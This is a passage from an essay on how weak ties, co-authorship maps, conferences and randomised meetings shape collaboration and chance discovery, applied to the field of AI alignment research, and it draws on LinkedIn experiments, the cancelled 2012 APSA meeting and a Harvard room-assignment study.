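| 11–45 | 2.4 | 14% |
| 46–71 | 1.7 | 37% |
| 72–100 | 1.5 | 43% |

Senior and better-educated managers also had higher ratings, but these differences disappeared when Burt controlled for constraint. He explains the pattern as the result of people bringing ideas that are ordinary in one group to another group where they are valuable. The haematologist's suggestion about Peter Agre's unwanted protein fits this explanation well.

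The study measured the quality of ideas directly, which is rare, but it does not show that bridging contacts cause good ideas. Managers with good ideas may get more invitations to talk to other departments. Each judge ran the supply chain of a large business unit and dealt daily with problems between units, so the judges may also have favoured ideas about those problems, which bridging managers would know best. Burt doubts this possibility but says that only an experiment could settle it. The ideas were also suggestions that managers produced on request, rather than accidents that somebody had to notice.

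Burt's second finding, which is quoted less often, was that the ideas hardly spread. Of the colleagues managers had discussed their ideas with, 74% were among the three most central people in the manager's own circle. Managers in a position to carry an idea across the company mostly told it to people they already talked to. Betley, too, first mentioned his odd score at home. A bridge between groups may help someone have an idea without helping that idea spread to the other group.

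### Twenty million people on LinkedIn

LinkedIn came close to assigning people to networks at random, which Burt could not do with the managers he studied. In experiments between 2015 and 2019, the company randomly assigned members to different versions of "People You May Know", the feature that recommends new contacts. Some versions led people to form more weak ties and others more strong ones. A team from LinkedIn, Harvard Business School, Stanford and MIT later analysed the experiments and published the results in 2022. The data covered over 20 million members, 2 billion new ties and 600,000 new jobs.

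The team measured the strength of a tie in two ways. One was the number of messages two members exchanged. The other was the overlap between their contacts,

strength = *M* / (*D*₁ + *D*₂ − *M* − 2),

where *M* is the number of contacts they share and *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the numbers of contacts each has. The 2 removes the two members themselves. If both have 100 contacts and share 10 of them, the strength is 10/188, or about 0.05. If they share 60, it is 60/138, or about 0.43.

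The team called its outcome a job transmission and counted one whenever a member joined a company where a contact had already been working for at least a year, if the two had been in contact for at least a year by then. The team did not check whether the contact had passed anything on.

In the raw data, strong ties were associated with more job transmissions than weak ones, as earlier studies on Facebook had found. But people about to change jobs may behave differently on the site, and close colleagues may follow each other from firm to firm for other reasons. The team therefore used only the differences in new ties caused by the random assignment, a technique known as instrumental variables. This reversed the result, with weaker ties leading to more job moves.

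When the team measured tie strength by shared contacts, moderately weak ties were the most useful. The chance that a tie led to a job move rose up to about ten shared contacts and then fell. Perhaps two people with almost no contacts in common have little to tell each other that either could use. When the team measured strength by messaging, the ties with the least messaging produced the most job moves and those with the most produced the fewest, with little difference among the ties in between.

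The effect also varied by industry. Weak ties led to more job applications than strong ones in industries that use a lot of software, suit remote work or lend themselves to machine learning, while strong ties led to more in industries that use little software. Alignment research would clearly belong to the first group. This part of the analysis counts only applications, because the larger experiment took place in 2019 and not enough time had passed to see who got the jobs.

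The LinkedIn data are the strongest causal evidence on weak ties, but they have ordinary limits. LinkedIn could recommend contacts but couldn't make anyone accept them, and the members who saw the recommendations were slightly younger than average and keener to find work. The peak at ten shared contacts may also not apply to alignment research, because in a field of about 600 full-time researchers, two strangers may easily have more than ten acquaintances in common.

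More importantly, the LinkedIn data are about jobs, not ideas. A job tip is short, and anyone who hears it can roughly judge its value. But an odd experimental result may take an hour to explain, and the listener may need to know the subject well to see why it is odd. Close colleagues are more likely to spend that hour together. Strong ties could therefore help more with sharing findings than with finding jobs, and the LinkedIn data don't rule this out.

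### A map of 200 papers

The available maps of alignment research show who has written papers together. Co-authors usually spend months in regular contact and help each other, so they have strong ties by Granovetter's definition. A co-authorship map therefore leaves out most of the acquaintances he thought were most likely to be bridges between groups.

*What holds AI safety together?*, a LessWrong post by Anna Thieser and a fellow doctoral student in social science, maps 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, written by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. The two students picked the papers by hand, starting from landmark papers and following X, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and prominent researchers' publication lists. They checked their selection against four expert reading lists.

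Every paper on the map links each of its authors to all the others. For a paper with *n* authors, each link has a weight of 1/√(*n* − 1), so that papers with many authors do not dominate the map.

| Authors on the paper | Weight of each pair | Number of pairs | Total weight of the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 5,050 | 505 |

The correction is mild. A pair on the 101-author paper counts a fifth as much as a pair on the five-author paper, but there are 505 times as many pairs, so the 101-author paper still adds about a hundred times as much weight. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of its square root would give every author the same total from every paper.

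The students used betweenness to find the people who link different parts of the map. A person's betweenness is the number of pairs of other people whose shortest connecting path runs through that person. Among the five researchers, Cara scores 4, because Ann and Ben can each reach Dev and Eva only through her. Dev scores 3, for the paths from Ann, Ben and Cara to Eva. The other three score 0. If a pair has several equally short paths, a person's score for that pair is the fraction of those paths that run through that person.

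More than 95% of the authors belong to one connected network, although academics and company researchers form distinct clusters within it. Authors with more than one affiliation across their papers made up less than 10% of all authors but over 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness. Most of them had moved between sectors in mid-career, rather than leaving for industry as students.

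These percentages are consistent if most authors tie at zero, so that far fewer than a quarter of the 1,815 authors are above the cut-off. A full quarter would be about 450 authors, and 60% of that is 270, which is more than the roughly 180 who make up 10% of all authors. Such a tie is very likely, because an author with only one paper on the map scores zero. That paper's authors are all directly linked to one another, so none of them needs a go-between.

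This also weakens the finding about affiliations. A researcher needs at least two papers to change affiliation between papers and at least two to score above zero, so some of the overlap would appear even if moving between a university and a company didn't affect anyone's contacts. A fair test would compare people who moved with people who wrote as many papers but didn't move. It's still plausible that movers are bridges, since they keep old co-authors and gain new ones, but we can't tell from the 60% figure how much moving contributes.

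A second map shows institutions instead of people. The strength of a link between two institutions depends on how many authors each supplied. For a ten-author paper, it is ln(1 + 5 × 5) = 3.3 if each supplied five authors, and ln(1 + 9 × 1) = 2.3 if one supplied nine and the other one. On this map, the students ranked institutions by eigenvector centrality, which gives an institution a high score if it has strong links to others that also score highly. Elite universities rank highest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the most papers on the map but rank much lower.

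The students call the companies insular, and in their co-authorship they are. A paper written entirely inside Anthropic adds no link to the institution map, so a company can publish a great deal and stay near the edge. Low centrality doesn't show that the company's researchers talk to few outsiders, or that outsiders make little use of their work. The students also report an assortativity of 0.087, on a scale where 1 means institutions work only with their own type and 0 means type makes no difference. This is surprisingly low for a field with distinct clusters, and it suggests that a good deal of collaboration crosses between universities, companies and non-profits.

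### The missing fellowship papers

Readers of the post objected that 200 papers were too few. One pointed out that fellowship programmes list the papers they have contributed to. MATS alone had about 185, and the programmes and similar groups together had perhaps 400 to 500, many of which would not be on the map. The same reader thought universities might look so central because these programmes borrow their mentors from other institutions.

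The students agreed that the universities' position could be an artefact. A fellow might work with a company mentor for three months and still list their doctoral university on the paper. The link would then appear on the map as the university's, although the programme had made it. The students promised to check how common this is and to go through the lists.

Including the missing papers might also make the frontier labs look less insular, if their staff write papers with the outside fellows they mentor. A sample of well-known papers could easily miss these, because newcomers' papers seldom make it onto reading lists.

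Another reader suggested also tracing citations, noting that around 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the papers on the map. Thieser replied that citation counts are hard to compare across papers of different ages in a field of preprints and forum posts, and that a citation can be approving or critical, whereas co-authors have openly agreed to work together. That is a good reason to use co-authorship to study collaboration, but it is less convincing for chance discovery, because a stranger who reads a paper and sees what its authors missed will appear only in the citations.

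### The gap between AI safety and AI ethics

Critics often call AI safety inward-looking, a charge that Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* discusses. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, test one part of that charge with a much larger map, which covers both AI safety and AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies present harms such as discrimination by algorithms. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then filtered them with 216 keywords and a language model, in that order, which left 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field and conclude that a schism divides the two.

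A paper counts as pure safety if all its keyword matches are on the safety list, pure ethics if they are all on the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. Authors get their labels from their papers in the same way. Roytburg and Miller mapped only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and 51% of these were mixed.

It is hard to see how 83.1% of ties can join people on the same side when half the people are on neither, but the other percentages help explain it. Safety authors have 73.5% of their ties with other safety authors, and ethics authors have 68.2% of theirs with other ethics authors. Both figures are lower than the overall one because a tie between the sides counts against both sides' percentages but only once in the total. One can work backwards from these percentages to the ties themselves.

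| Kind of tie | Out of every 100 counted |
|---|---|
| Between two safety authors | 47 |
| Between two ethics authors | 36 |
| Between a safety author and an ethics author | 17 |

The three published percentages agree to the decimal place if these are the only kinds of tie, so ties with mixed authors can't be a separate category. Roytburg and Miller don't explain whether they left those ties out or assigned each mixed author to the nearer side. If they left them out, the figure ignores the ties of half the people on the map, who are also the most likely to connect the two sides. If they assigned each mixed author to a side, a researcher who publishes on both subjects can count as evidence that the subjects are separate.

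If people on this map chose co-authors without regard to side, about 51 of every 100 counted ties would still stay within one side, so 83 is well above chance. But some of the excess comes from how people are labeled. A paper's keywords help determine the label of each person who wrote it, so co-authors will tend to match even if nobody prefers to work with their own side.

The corresponding figures for papers show a weaker divide. Two papers are linked if they share an author, and only 46.5% of safety papers' links go to other safety papers, which leaves 53.5% going to ethics papers. Many people evidently write both kinds, so the two fields don't seem sharply split.

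### How much depends on a few people

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the contact between the fields is fragile. According to their abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the bridging connections. Their detailed results give a similar figure for authors. They found that 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety authors and ethics authors run through the 5% of authors with the most co-authors.

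The shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers do run mostly through a few people, but almost all of that concentration comes from the network as a whole rather than from the border between the two fields. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels over the same map, the top 5% still carried 86.4% of the paths. Most shortest paths in this network run through a few prolific people wherever they start and end.

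They then removed the 100 best-connected authors, and the share of paths running through the top 1% dropped from 58% to zero, which they take as a sign of extreme fragility. But the share also dropped to zero when they did this after shuffling the labels or rewiring the ties at random, and the remaining paths may run through other people. A better argument for fragility is that removing the top 400 authors raises the proportion of ties within one side from 83.1% to 90.7%. Well-connected people do seem to account for more than their share of ties between the sides, though removing 400 is drastic, since it takes out nearly 9% of the map.

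The preprint's appendix also reports how many pairs of authors can reach each other within a given number of steps, where one step leads from an author to a co-author.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

With shuffled labels, 21.5% of safety-ethics author pairs would connect within five steps, so the observed 16.9% points to some separation. But at five steps, an ethics author is easier to reach from the safety side than from within ethics. The table shows a compact safety community and a more scattered ethics community at least as clearly as it shows a gap between them.

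The keyword lists have problems too. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", which occur in papers of every kind. "AI transparency" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list. When Roytburg and Miller tried the keywords on 225 papers they had sorted by hand, they found false-positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. They therefore added the language model, which agreed well with human judges on which papers belonged in the collection. But whether a paper is classed as safety or ethics still depends on the keyword count.

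They also left out journals, company reports and preprints, the last because preprints often duplicate conference papers and have not been peer reviewed. But much alignment research appears only in these places, and authors who publish that way are missing from the map or appear with only some of their co-authors. The map is best read as showing academic conference research on safety and ethics, of which alignment is one part.

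### Where the two surprise findings would appear

Emergent misalignment and grokking give a rough check on what co-authorship maps pick up. On the students' map, the Nature paper on emergent misalignment, which has nine authors, would add 36 pairs with a weight of 0.35 each. These links would all date from publication, and some may have formed only because there was a discovery to write up. Dated maps would help if they showed which authors had worked together before the finding.

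The co-authorship map would not show that the finding relied on a borrowed dataset and model, because using someone's work doesn't make you their co-author. For the same reason, the map would have no line between the OpenAI team that found grokking and Nanda's group.

The maps also don't show who found something by chance, so they can't tell us whether people with high betweenness make more chance discoveries. One could mark the researchers with known chance discoveries on a map and compare their betweenness with everyone else's. This would be weak evidence, because there are only a handful of cases and prolific researchers are likely to have both higher betweenness and more chance discoveries.

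The maps are more useful for practical purposes. If few papers join two groups that work on similar problems, a workshop organiser has a reason to invite both, and can use betweenness to find people who might introduce them. The workshop may still have no effect. Granovetter thought that maintaining weak ties may be the most important thing meetings and conventions do for a profession. But a co-authorship map doesn't show the tie between two researchers who meet at a workshop and exchange a single useful message a year later.

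## A conference cancelled by a hurricane and the case for alignment workshops

To find out whether a conference creates new working relationships, one would compare what happens when it is held with what happens when it is cancelled. Hurricane Isaac made that comparison possible in political science in 2012. The American Political Science Association (APSA) was due to start its annual meeting in New Orleans on 30 August, but called it off with less than 48 hours' notice as the hurricane approached. About 3,000 people from more than 700 institutions present papers at the meeting each year. APSA had already published the programme, so there is a full list of the people who would have met.

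### The people who never met

In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, Leon and McQuillin (2018) tested whether the people on that list later wrote fewer papers with one another than people whose meetings went ahead. They used difference-in-differences, with the three previous APSA meetings as the baseline and the Midwest Political Science Association's meetings as the control group. The Midwest meeting has almost the same format and takes place in April, so the 2012 meeting ended months before the storm.

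The eight programmes listed 17,467 academics. The team counted any two people on the same programme as a possible pair, which made about 86 million pairs, then searched 113,895 working papers and 199,692 published articles for joint work. They left out pairs who were already presenting a paper together, and any work that came out soon after a meeting, because its authors had probably almost finished it by the time of the meeting.

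Any given pair of participants is very unlikely to write together. At the 2009 APSA meeting, about six pairs in every 100,000 later did. But each participant had thousands of possible partners, and across all eight meetings 15.6% of participants later wrote with at least one other. The cancellation lowered that share by 2.4 percentage points, a relative drop that Campos and colleagues put at around 16%. The true drop could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 4.1 points, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

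The fall was significant only for collaborations between people at different institutions. One would expect this, since colleagues in one department can meet all year. The contrast is weak in the full sample, where collaborations between institutions fell by about 18% and those within institutions by about 15%, and the second figure could be noise. It is clearer among people the programme named as sole author, chair or discussant, who almost certainly meant to attend. In that group, collaborations between institutions fell by about 25% and those within institutions did not fall.

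It is less clear whether the meeting mainly connects specialists in the same subject. In the full sample, participants became about half as likely to write with someone from the same broad theme of the programme, while sharing a session made no measurable difference. Among the near-certain attendees, however, the estimated loss was larger between themes than within them, and neither estimate was very precise. This gap matters for chance discovery because we can't tell from the study how often a conference leads to a conversation like Peter Agre's with the haematologist.

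### Weaker journals and tighter circles

Some of the people due to attend the cancelled conference in New Orleans still wrote articles together. Their articles appeared in journals that ranked, on average, five places lower on a list of 149, and were 9 percentage points less likely to be in a top-quarter journal. Conferences may help people find better-suited partners, or talking in person may improve the papers that the same partners would have written anyway.

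Campos and colleagues tested the second explanation on papers already in the programme. If talking in person matters, the cancellation should have done more harm to papers with two authors due to attend than to papers with one. They found no difference, but only 59 published papers had two near-certain attendees, so they could easily have missed a real one. They favour the first explanation, partly because of what happened to clustering.

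A person's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs among their co-authors who have also written with each other. For someone with *k* co-authors it is

*C* = (pairs of co-authors who have written together) / (*k*(*k* − 1)/2).

Suppose the ties between Ann, Ben, Cara, Dev and Eva are joint papers. Ann's two co-authors, Ben and Cara, have written together, so her coefficient is 1. Cara's three co-authors form three pairs, and only Ann and Ben have written together, so her coefficient is 1/3.

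The coefficient fell over time for every year's participants. It fell by 0.039 to 0.047 for the APSA meetings of 2009 to 2011, but by only 0.030 for the cancelled meeting. People who missed the conference still found new co-authors, but apparently more often inside their existing circles. That fits Granovetter's guess that conventions matter because they maintain weak ties. The evidence is not strong, because the fall was already shrinking each year before the hurricane, and with controls the effect is significant only if one leaves out people who went to both associations' meetings in the same year.

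### Did the storm cost 76 papers?

Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* (2017) reported that the hurricane led to 76 fewer joint papers by participants, 548 instead of the expected 624. In the study itself, the 76 are pairs of collaborators, not papers. Three participants who write one paper together count as three pairs, while two who write three papers together count as one.

| What is counted | If the meeting had gone ahead | After the cancellation | Fall |
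|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of participants who later wrote together | 624 | 548 | 12% |
| Participants who later wrote with at least one other | 15.6% | 13.2% | About 16% |

The two falls also come from different calculations. The 76 comes from subtracting simple averages, as in the burst-pipe example. A regression on pairs, with controls, implies about 65 lost collaborations. The 16% comes from a regression that compares the same person's record across several meetings and allows for earlier publications and co-authors. That regression gives a fall of 2.4 points, while simple subtraction would give 1.6. Times Higher Education also reports 18%, which is the same 2.4 points as a share of 13.2% instead of 15.6%.

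The hurricane probably changed whom political scientists wrote with more than how much they wrote. The participants' total output did not fall detectably. The estimate is one fewer published paper per hundred participants, with a margin of error of four either way. They seem to have written slightly more with people who were not on the programme, although that rise could be chance.

### Papers that fewer people cited

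Two of the three economists, de Leon and McQuillin (2020), had also followed the papers on the programmes, in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*. They used 29,142 papers from the same eight meetings and looked up citations for all the APSA papers and a fifth of the Midwest ones. Four years on, 14.5% of the papers from the cancelled meeting had at least one citation. They estimate that the share would have been five to six percentage points higher if the meeting had taken place. The effect on reaching five citations was too small to distinguish from zero. When they kept only papers that closely resembled each other across the two associations, the estimated effect on getting at least one citation was a little smaller and no longer statistically significant.

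A conference could raise a paper's citations by advertising it to participants, or by giving the author comments and encouragement that help them improve and finish it. If advertising were the main reason, the extra citations should come mostly from other participants. For authors with no earlier publications, they came from both participants and outsiders, which points to the second explanation. Papers from the cancelled meeting were also less likely to be on Google Scholar two years later, so some authors may have abandoned theirs.

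The cancellation did not significantly reduce well-published authors' overall chance of being cited, but they lost citations from people who would have been in the same session. Conferences appear to help these authors by advertising their papers, and less-established authors, who gain the most overall, by giving them feedback.

Two of the four steps in a chance discovery are others learning of a find, which advertising helps, and someone following it up, which maturing helps. In the older anecdotes, contact seemed to matter least for follow-up, so the result for new authors is some evidence that contact does help there. New authors are also the people most likely to drop an odd result because nobody has told them it is interesting.

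The study probably understates the effect of a meeting. Participants could still discover each other's papers through the printed programme that the association posted to everyone, and most speakers must have already prepared their talks when the meeting was cancelled two days before it was due to start.

### Other things that were unusual about 2012

Both studies rest on one cancelled meeting in one discipline, so the effects of anything else unusual about that meeting would be mistaken for effects of the storm. One possible example is a boycott. Before the hurricane, 1,109 academics had signed a petition to boycott the meeting because Louisiana refused to recognise same-sex marriages, and only 30 of them registered for New Orleans. Campos and colleagues found no sign that the signers went to the Midwest meeting instead, or that they differed from other participants in ways the data could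 show.

The job market is more worrying, because universities interview candidates at the APSA meeting and the storm stopped those interviews too. A candidate who ends up in a different department will have different co-authors. The share of candidates who found academic posts that year matched the share in the years before and after, though slightly more of them took temporary research posts. Campos and colleagues argue that a hiring effect would have shown up across all their measures of publication, and it did not. Their argument is reasonable, but they could not observe who would have hired whom had the meeting gone ahead.

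Neither study measures discovery, only joint papers and citations.

### Where alignment researchers meet

Alignment has nothing as large as the APSA meeting. Its best-documented gatherings are the Alignment Workshops, run by the Berkeley research organisation FAR.AI, often alongside a big machine-learning conference so that people can attend both in one trip. FAR.AI's reports, from *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), give attendance figures and describe the talks. ILIAD is a conference on the mathematical side of alignment. Its organisers' *Announcing: ILIADIII* (2026) calls it an "unconference", meaning that participants propose and lead the sessions. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* (2026) reports that the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) drew researchers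 from 65 countries.

| Meeting | Time and place | Attendance | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Workshop | April 2025, Singapore, the day before ICLR | Over 150 | One day of talks |
| Alignment Workshop | December 2025, San Diego, just before NeurIPS | Over 300 | Two days of talks, breakout discussions and one-on-one conversations |
| Alignment Workshop | March 2026, London | Over 200 | Two days of long and very short talks |
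| Alignment Workshop | July 2026, Seoul, alongside ICML | Nearly 200 | One day of talks and a panel |
| IASEAI | February 2026, Paris | Over 800 | Three days, with workshops and published proceedings |
| ILIAD | August 2026, Berkeley | Over 100 expected | Five days of participant-led sessions |

These gatherings are large for such a small field. An estimated 600 people worked full-time on technical safety in 2025. The San Diego gathering drew half that number, though many attendees would not be in that count.

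FAR.AI's *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) names 34 speakers with their affiliations. Twelve were at universities or academic institutes, one of them also at the UK AI Security Institute. Eight were at Google DeepMind and five at government bodies. The other nine came from organisations such as Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, the think tank RAND and the fellowship programme MATS. Nobody on the list was from Anthropic or OpenAI, but *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) mentions speakers from both companies. In Seoul, researchers from Alibaba, Fudan University and Tsinghua University spoke at the same event as OpenAI's Noam Brown.

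The frontier labs looked insular on the co-authorship map, but their staff do at least attend and explain their work to outsiders. However, speaker lists don't show who was in the audience or how many were independent researchers.

Large machine-learning conferences also host alignment workshops. The *Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker*, a calendar of events, lists workshops at ICML 2026 on interpretability, on alignment with many people's differing values and on technical AI governance. These workshops put alignment researchers in the same building as people from the rest of machine learning. In *NeurIPS 2025* (2025), one attendee describes presenting three papers at the interpretability workshop and names a talk by Chris Olah of Anthropic among the highlights of the conference.

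IASEAI aims at a different gap, between safety and ethics, which Roytburg and Miller call a schism. The German research centre DFKI (2026) helped run a session there to strengthen collaboration between disciplines. AAAI Press is handling the proceedings for the accepted 2026 papers, so someone could later check whether safety and ethics authors on the programme started writing papers together.

### Who gets in and what they can say

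Entry to the Alignment Workshops is selective. *My First AI Safety Workshop*, a newcomer's account of the London meeting, says that roughly 15% of applicants from one fellowship programme were invited, and that the programme accepts fewer than 1% of its applicants. Attendees could use an app to see who else was coming and book conversations. The writer had three or four booked conversations a day, and had others over coffee and meals, or by joining someone else's appointment when the topics overlapped.

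The app reduces the time and effort of finding out who would be worth talking to. But people can only look up topics they already know they care about, so unplanned conversations may be more likely to lead to a surprise. Selecting attendees also has a drawback, if political science is any guide, because people without a track record gained the most from the APSA meeting. Other meetings are easier to get into. The *AI Safety Tracker* lists a free one-day conference in Oxford in May 2026 that welcomed people with no research experience, and tickets to ILIAD were free in 2025, according to *Announcing ILIAD2*.

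According to the event page for the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, every interaction at the venue and on the event's platforms was off the record unless a participant explicitly agreed to publication or a speaker chose to go on the record. The rule may make it easier for company staff to mention something odd they have seen, but it also makes people less likely to document a discovery that began that way.

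One talk shows how a workshop can help researchers follow up a surprising finding. In Singapore in April 2025, two months after the first paper on emergent misalignment, Evans (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, presented unpublished results. They included the stronger effect in GPT-4.1, misalignment in models without the usual training to be helpful, and misalignment in step-by-step reasoning models trained on harmful medical advice. Evans said that members of the team were in the room or at ICLR that week and invited people to talk to them. He closed by asking whether researchers could predict such behaviour instead of learning of it through "unhappy accidents".

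The audience therefore heard all this before it was in print. The Imperial College study that came out in June also used bad medical advice, but Mia Taylor worked with both groups, so the idea could have passed between them through her without any workshop. There is no record that anyone in the audience began a project because of the talk.

### What came of the meetings

No organiser of these conferences appears to have published a count of the collaborations that followed. FAR.AI says on its *Events* page that its events help people form lasting connections, and supports this with praise from participants. One professor calls the Alignment Workshop the most productive academic event per unit of time he has been to. ILIAD has its own journal, and *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) reports nine papers in the first issue. Papers for the second issue were due two months before the conference it accompanied,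 so they cannot have resulted from people meeting there.

A smaller workshop did lead to a joint paper. In April 2024 FAR.AI brought together scientists who had independently arrived at similar ideas about giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. According to its list of *Past Events*, they wrote a position paper on their shared principles. The meeting sounds useful, but chance played little part in it because the organisers knew beforehand what the guests had in common.

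The best figures come from an older and more modest event. *AI Safety Europe Retreat 2023 Retrospective* (Wache, 2023) reports a survey of participants four months after the retreat. Thirty-six people replied, about 54% of those who attended. Of these, 26 had made useful connections, seven had started research collaborations with people from the retreat, and one had taken up a research topic they would not otherwise have worked on. The seven who had started collaborations were 19% of respondents, but would be only about 10% of attendees if nobody who ignored the survey had started one.

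Wache's survey had no comparison group, so it could not separate the collaborations the retreat caused from those that would have happened anyway. The hurricane made that comparison possible for the APSA meeting. Without meeting in New Orleans, 13.2% of the participants wrote together, against an expected 15.6% if they had met, so the conference would have caused less than a sixth of the later collaborations among them. By the same ratio, the retreat would have caused only one collaboration out of seven. The retreat's effect was probably larger, since 28% of the political scientists already had a co-author on the same programme, and people at a retreat for a young field are likely to have had fewer.

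Oversubscribed workshops could test whether attending leads to collaboration by allocating some places at random, much as organisers at Harvard and at the Scialog meetings have randomised who talks to whom. They could reliably detect only a large effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 13.2% to 15.6%, a study would need about 3,400 attendees and as many people turned away, far more than the whole field. If a workshop doubled the share of people who start a collaboration from 10% to 20%, about 200 in each group would be enough, and London and Seoul each had roughly that many attendees.

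## Randomly assigned meetings at Harvard and the alignment fellowships

In early 2012, Harvard Medical School ran an experiment similar to such a lottery, but chance decided whom people met rather than who could attend. The school was offering up to $800,000 for new medical uses of advanced imaging, such as PET scans. Applicants first had to attend one of three evening events, and the organisers randomly assigned participants to twelve rooms, four each evening. Ambition, shared interests and anything else that leads people to work together should therefore have been about equally common among pairs in the same room and pairs in different rooms.

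### Ninety minutes in the same room

Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, describe meetings of 402 participants from Harvard and its affiliated hospitals, with 28 to 43 people in each room. Each participant had submitted a short description of a medical problem that imaging might help with, and the organisers had turned it into a poster. Half the room stood by their posters for 45 minutes while the other half walked round, and then they swapped. Afterwards all participants received a booklet with everyone's poster and contact details. Applications were due on 8 March, about five weeks later.

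Of the pairs who came on the same evening, 0.28% of those in the same room applied together, compared with 0.16% of those in different rooms. Boudreau and colleagues attribute the difference to search costs, the time and effort needed to find out who would be worth working with, and on what. The booklet should have saved some of that time and effort, and Harvard already had a searchable public database of its researchers. People apparently learn things about a possible partner in conversation that they can't or don't look up.

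The effect is small in absolute terms. A room of 40 people contains 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs. About 1.2 of those pairs would be expected to apply together at 0.16%, the rate without meeting, and 2.2 at 0.28%, so the session produced about one extra joint application. Across all twelve rooms, 19 pairs applied together, where about 11 would have done so without meeting.

Even that estimate is uncertain. The rise from 0.16% to 0.28% is an increase of about 75%. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 112% for this increase, but the standard error in its main table implies a wider one, from slightly below zero to around 160%. The wider interval fits better with the paper's statement that the basic result is significant only at the 10% level. A room of 40 might have produced anywhere from no extra applications to two.

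Most participants found their partners outside the events. Two thirds of the 224 applications included only one person who had been at the events. Reviewers scored applications from same-room pairs no higher or lower than the others.

The whole increase came from pairs in the same clinical area, such as two neurologists. Readers can calculate the numbers of pairs from the published percentages.

| Pair | Same room | Different rooms |
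|---|---|---|
| Same clinical area | 11 of about 820 applied together (1.3%) | 9 of about 2,380 (0.4%) |
| Different clinical areas | 8 of about 5,880 (0.14%) | 24 of about 17,590 (0.14%) |

Sharing a room made no difference for people from different areas. Boudreau and colleagues report a rise from 0.35% to 0.94% for same-area pairs, but the second figure seems to be the size of the increase, not the level reached. Either way, the result counts against the hope that mixing specialties will quickly produce something new, though it rests on only 11 pairs.

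### The same people six years later

Five weeks is a short time to judge the results of a meeting, which can take years to appear. In 2013 the cell biologist William Earnshaw happened to hear Job Dekker and Leonid Mirny talk about their work on chromosomes, and realised that his laboratory had methods that could improve their computer models. He approached them after the talk, and the three laboratories published a joint paper in Science in 2018.

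Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020) tell this story in *Engineering serendipity*, then return to the Harvard participants, whose publications they followed from 2013 to 2018. They knew who had talked to whom because participants had worn sociometric badges, which register when two wearers face each other at close range. The team counted any contact of at least a minute. About a quarter of the badges failed, which left 306 people and 15,817 pairs.

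The published correlations imply that only about 17% of same-room pairs talked for at least a minute, compared with about 5% of pairs in different rooms, who could meet during the break. Because people choose whom to talk to, Lane and colleagues used instrumental variables, as the LinkedIn team did. In effect, they divided the difference in outcomes between same-room and different-room pairs, which the lottery had caused, by the difference in the share of pairs who talked. The difference in shares is about 0.13, so the method multiplies every difference in outcomes by nearly eight.

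On average, sharing a room had no effect on how many papers a pair wrote together. The effects appeared only when the team separated pairs by how similar they were. For joint papers and citations, the table groups pairs by clinical area, and for the spread of keywords, it groups them by how many subject keywords their earlier papers had in common.

| Estimated effect of talking | Little or no overlap | Some overlap | High overlap |
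|---|---|---|---|
| Joint papers | No clear change | 1.2 more | 1.0 fewer |
| Citations of each other's work | No clear change | 3.5 more, but uncertain | 3.1 fewer |
| Share of later keywords passed from one to the other | No clear change | Up from 4.1% to 7.7% | No clear change |

The keyword measure is the closest of the three to chance discovery. Keywords here are the standard subject terms that librarians and software assign to medical papers. Lane and colleagues counted a keyword as passed on if only one of the pair had used it before 2012 and the other used it after the event. For pairs with three to eleven keywords in common, talking led to about six new keywords per scientist, roughly as many as one paper carries. Pairs with fewer or more in common gained nothing measurable, so the benefit peaked among moderately similar pairs. Moderately weak ties on LinkedIn, with about ten shared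 contacts, showed a similar peak.

The figure of 1.2 extra papers is much less certain, with a confidence interval from −0.2 to 2.6. Only 1.9% of pairs, or about 300, had some overlap in clinical area, and about 80 of those shared a room. Without the multiplication by eight, these 80 pairs wrote about 0.2 more papers each than similar pairs in different rooms, or about 16 more altogether. One or two productive partnerships could account for most of those. Partial overlap arose when one person's proposal spanned two areas, such as neurology and endocrinology, and the other's matched only one of them. The result may therefore be due more to people working across two fields than to how similar the partners were.

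The losses among same-field pairs may be real, but they can't be as large as the estimates. According to the model, talking reduced the citations between two people in the same field from 0.9 to −2.2, but citation counts can't be negative. Same-field pairs also averaged only about 0.1 joint papers over the six years, so they couldn't have lost a whole paper on average. Perhaps people were influenced by posters they read without talking to the author, and the method wrongly attributed this influence to the few who did talk. Chance could also be the explanation, because a few pairs who had written together before probably wrote many of the later papers, and the lottery happened to put proportionally more of those pairs in different rooms. Lane and colleagues report that their results hold when they control for the pairs' characteristics.

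The abstract is also confusing because it says same-field pairs cite each other "between three and seven times less", when the figures are differences of roughly three to seven citations, not ratios. The team predicted that similarity would matter for all three outcomes on both measures, but only three of the six combinations showed the expected pattern.

### How similar should two people be?

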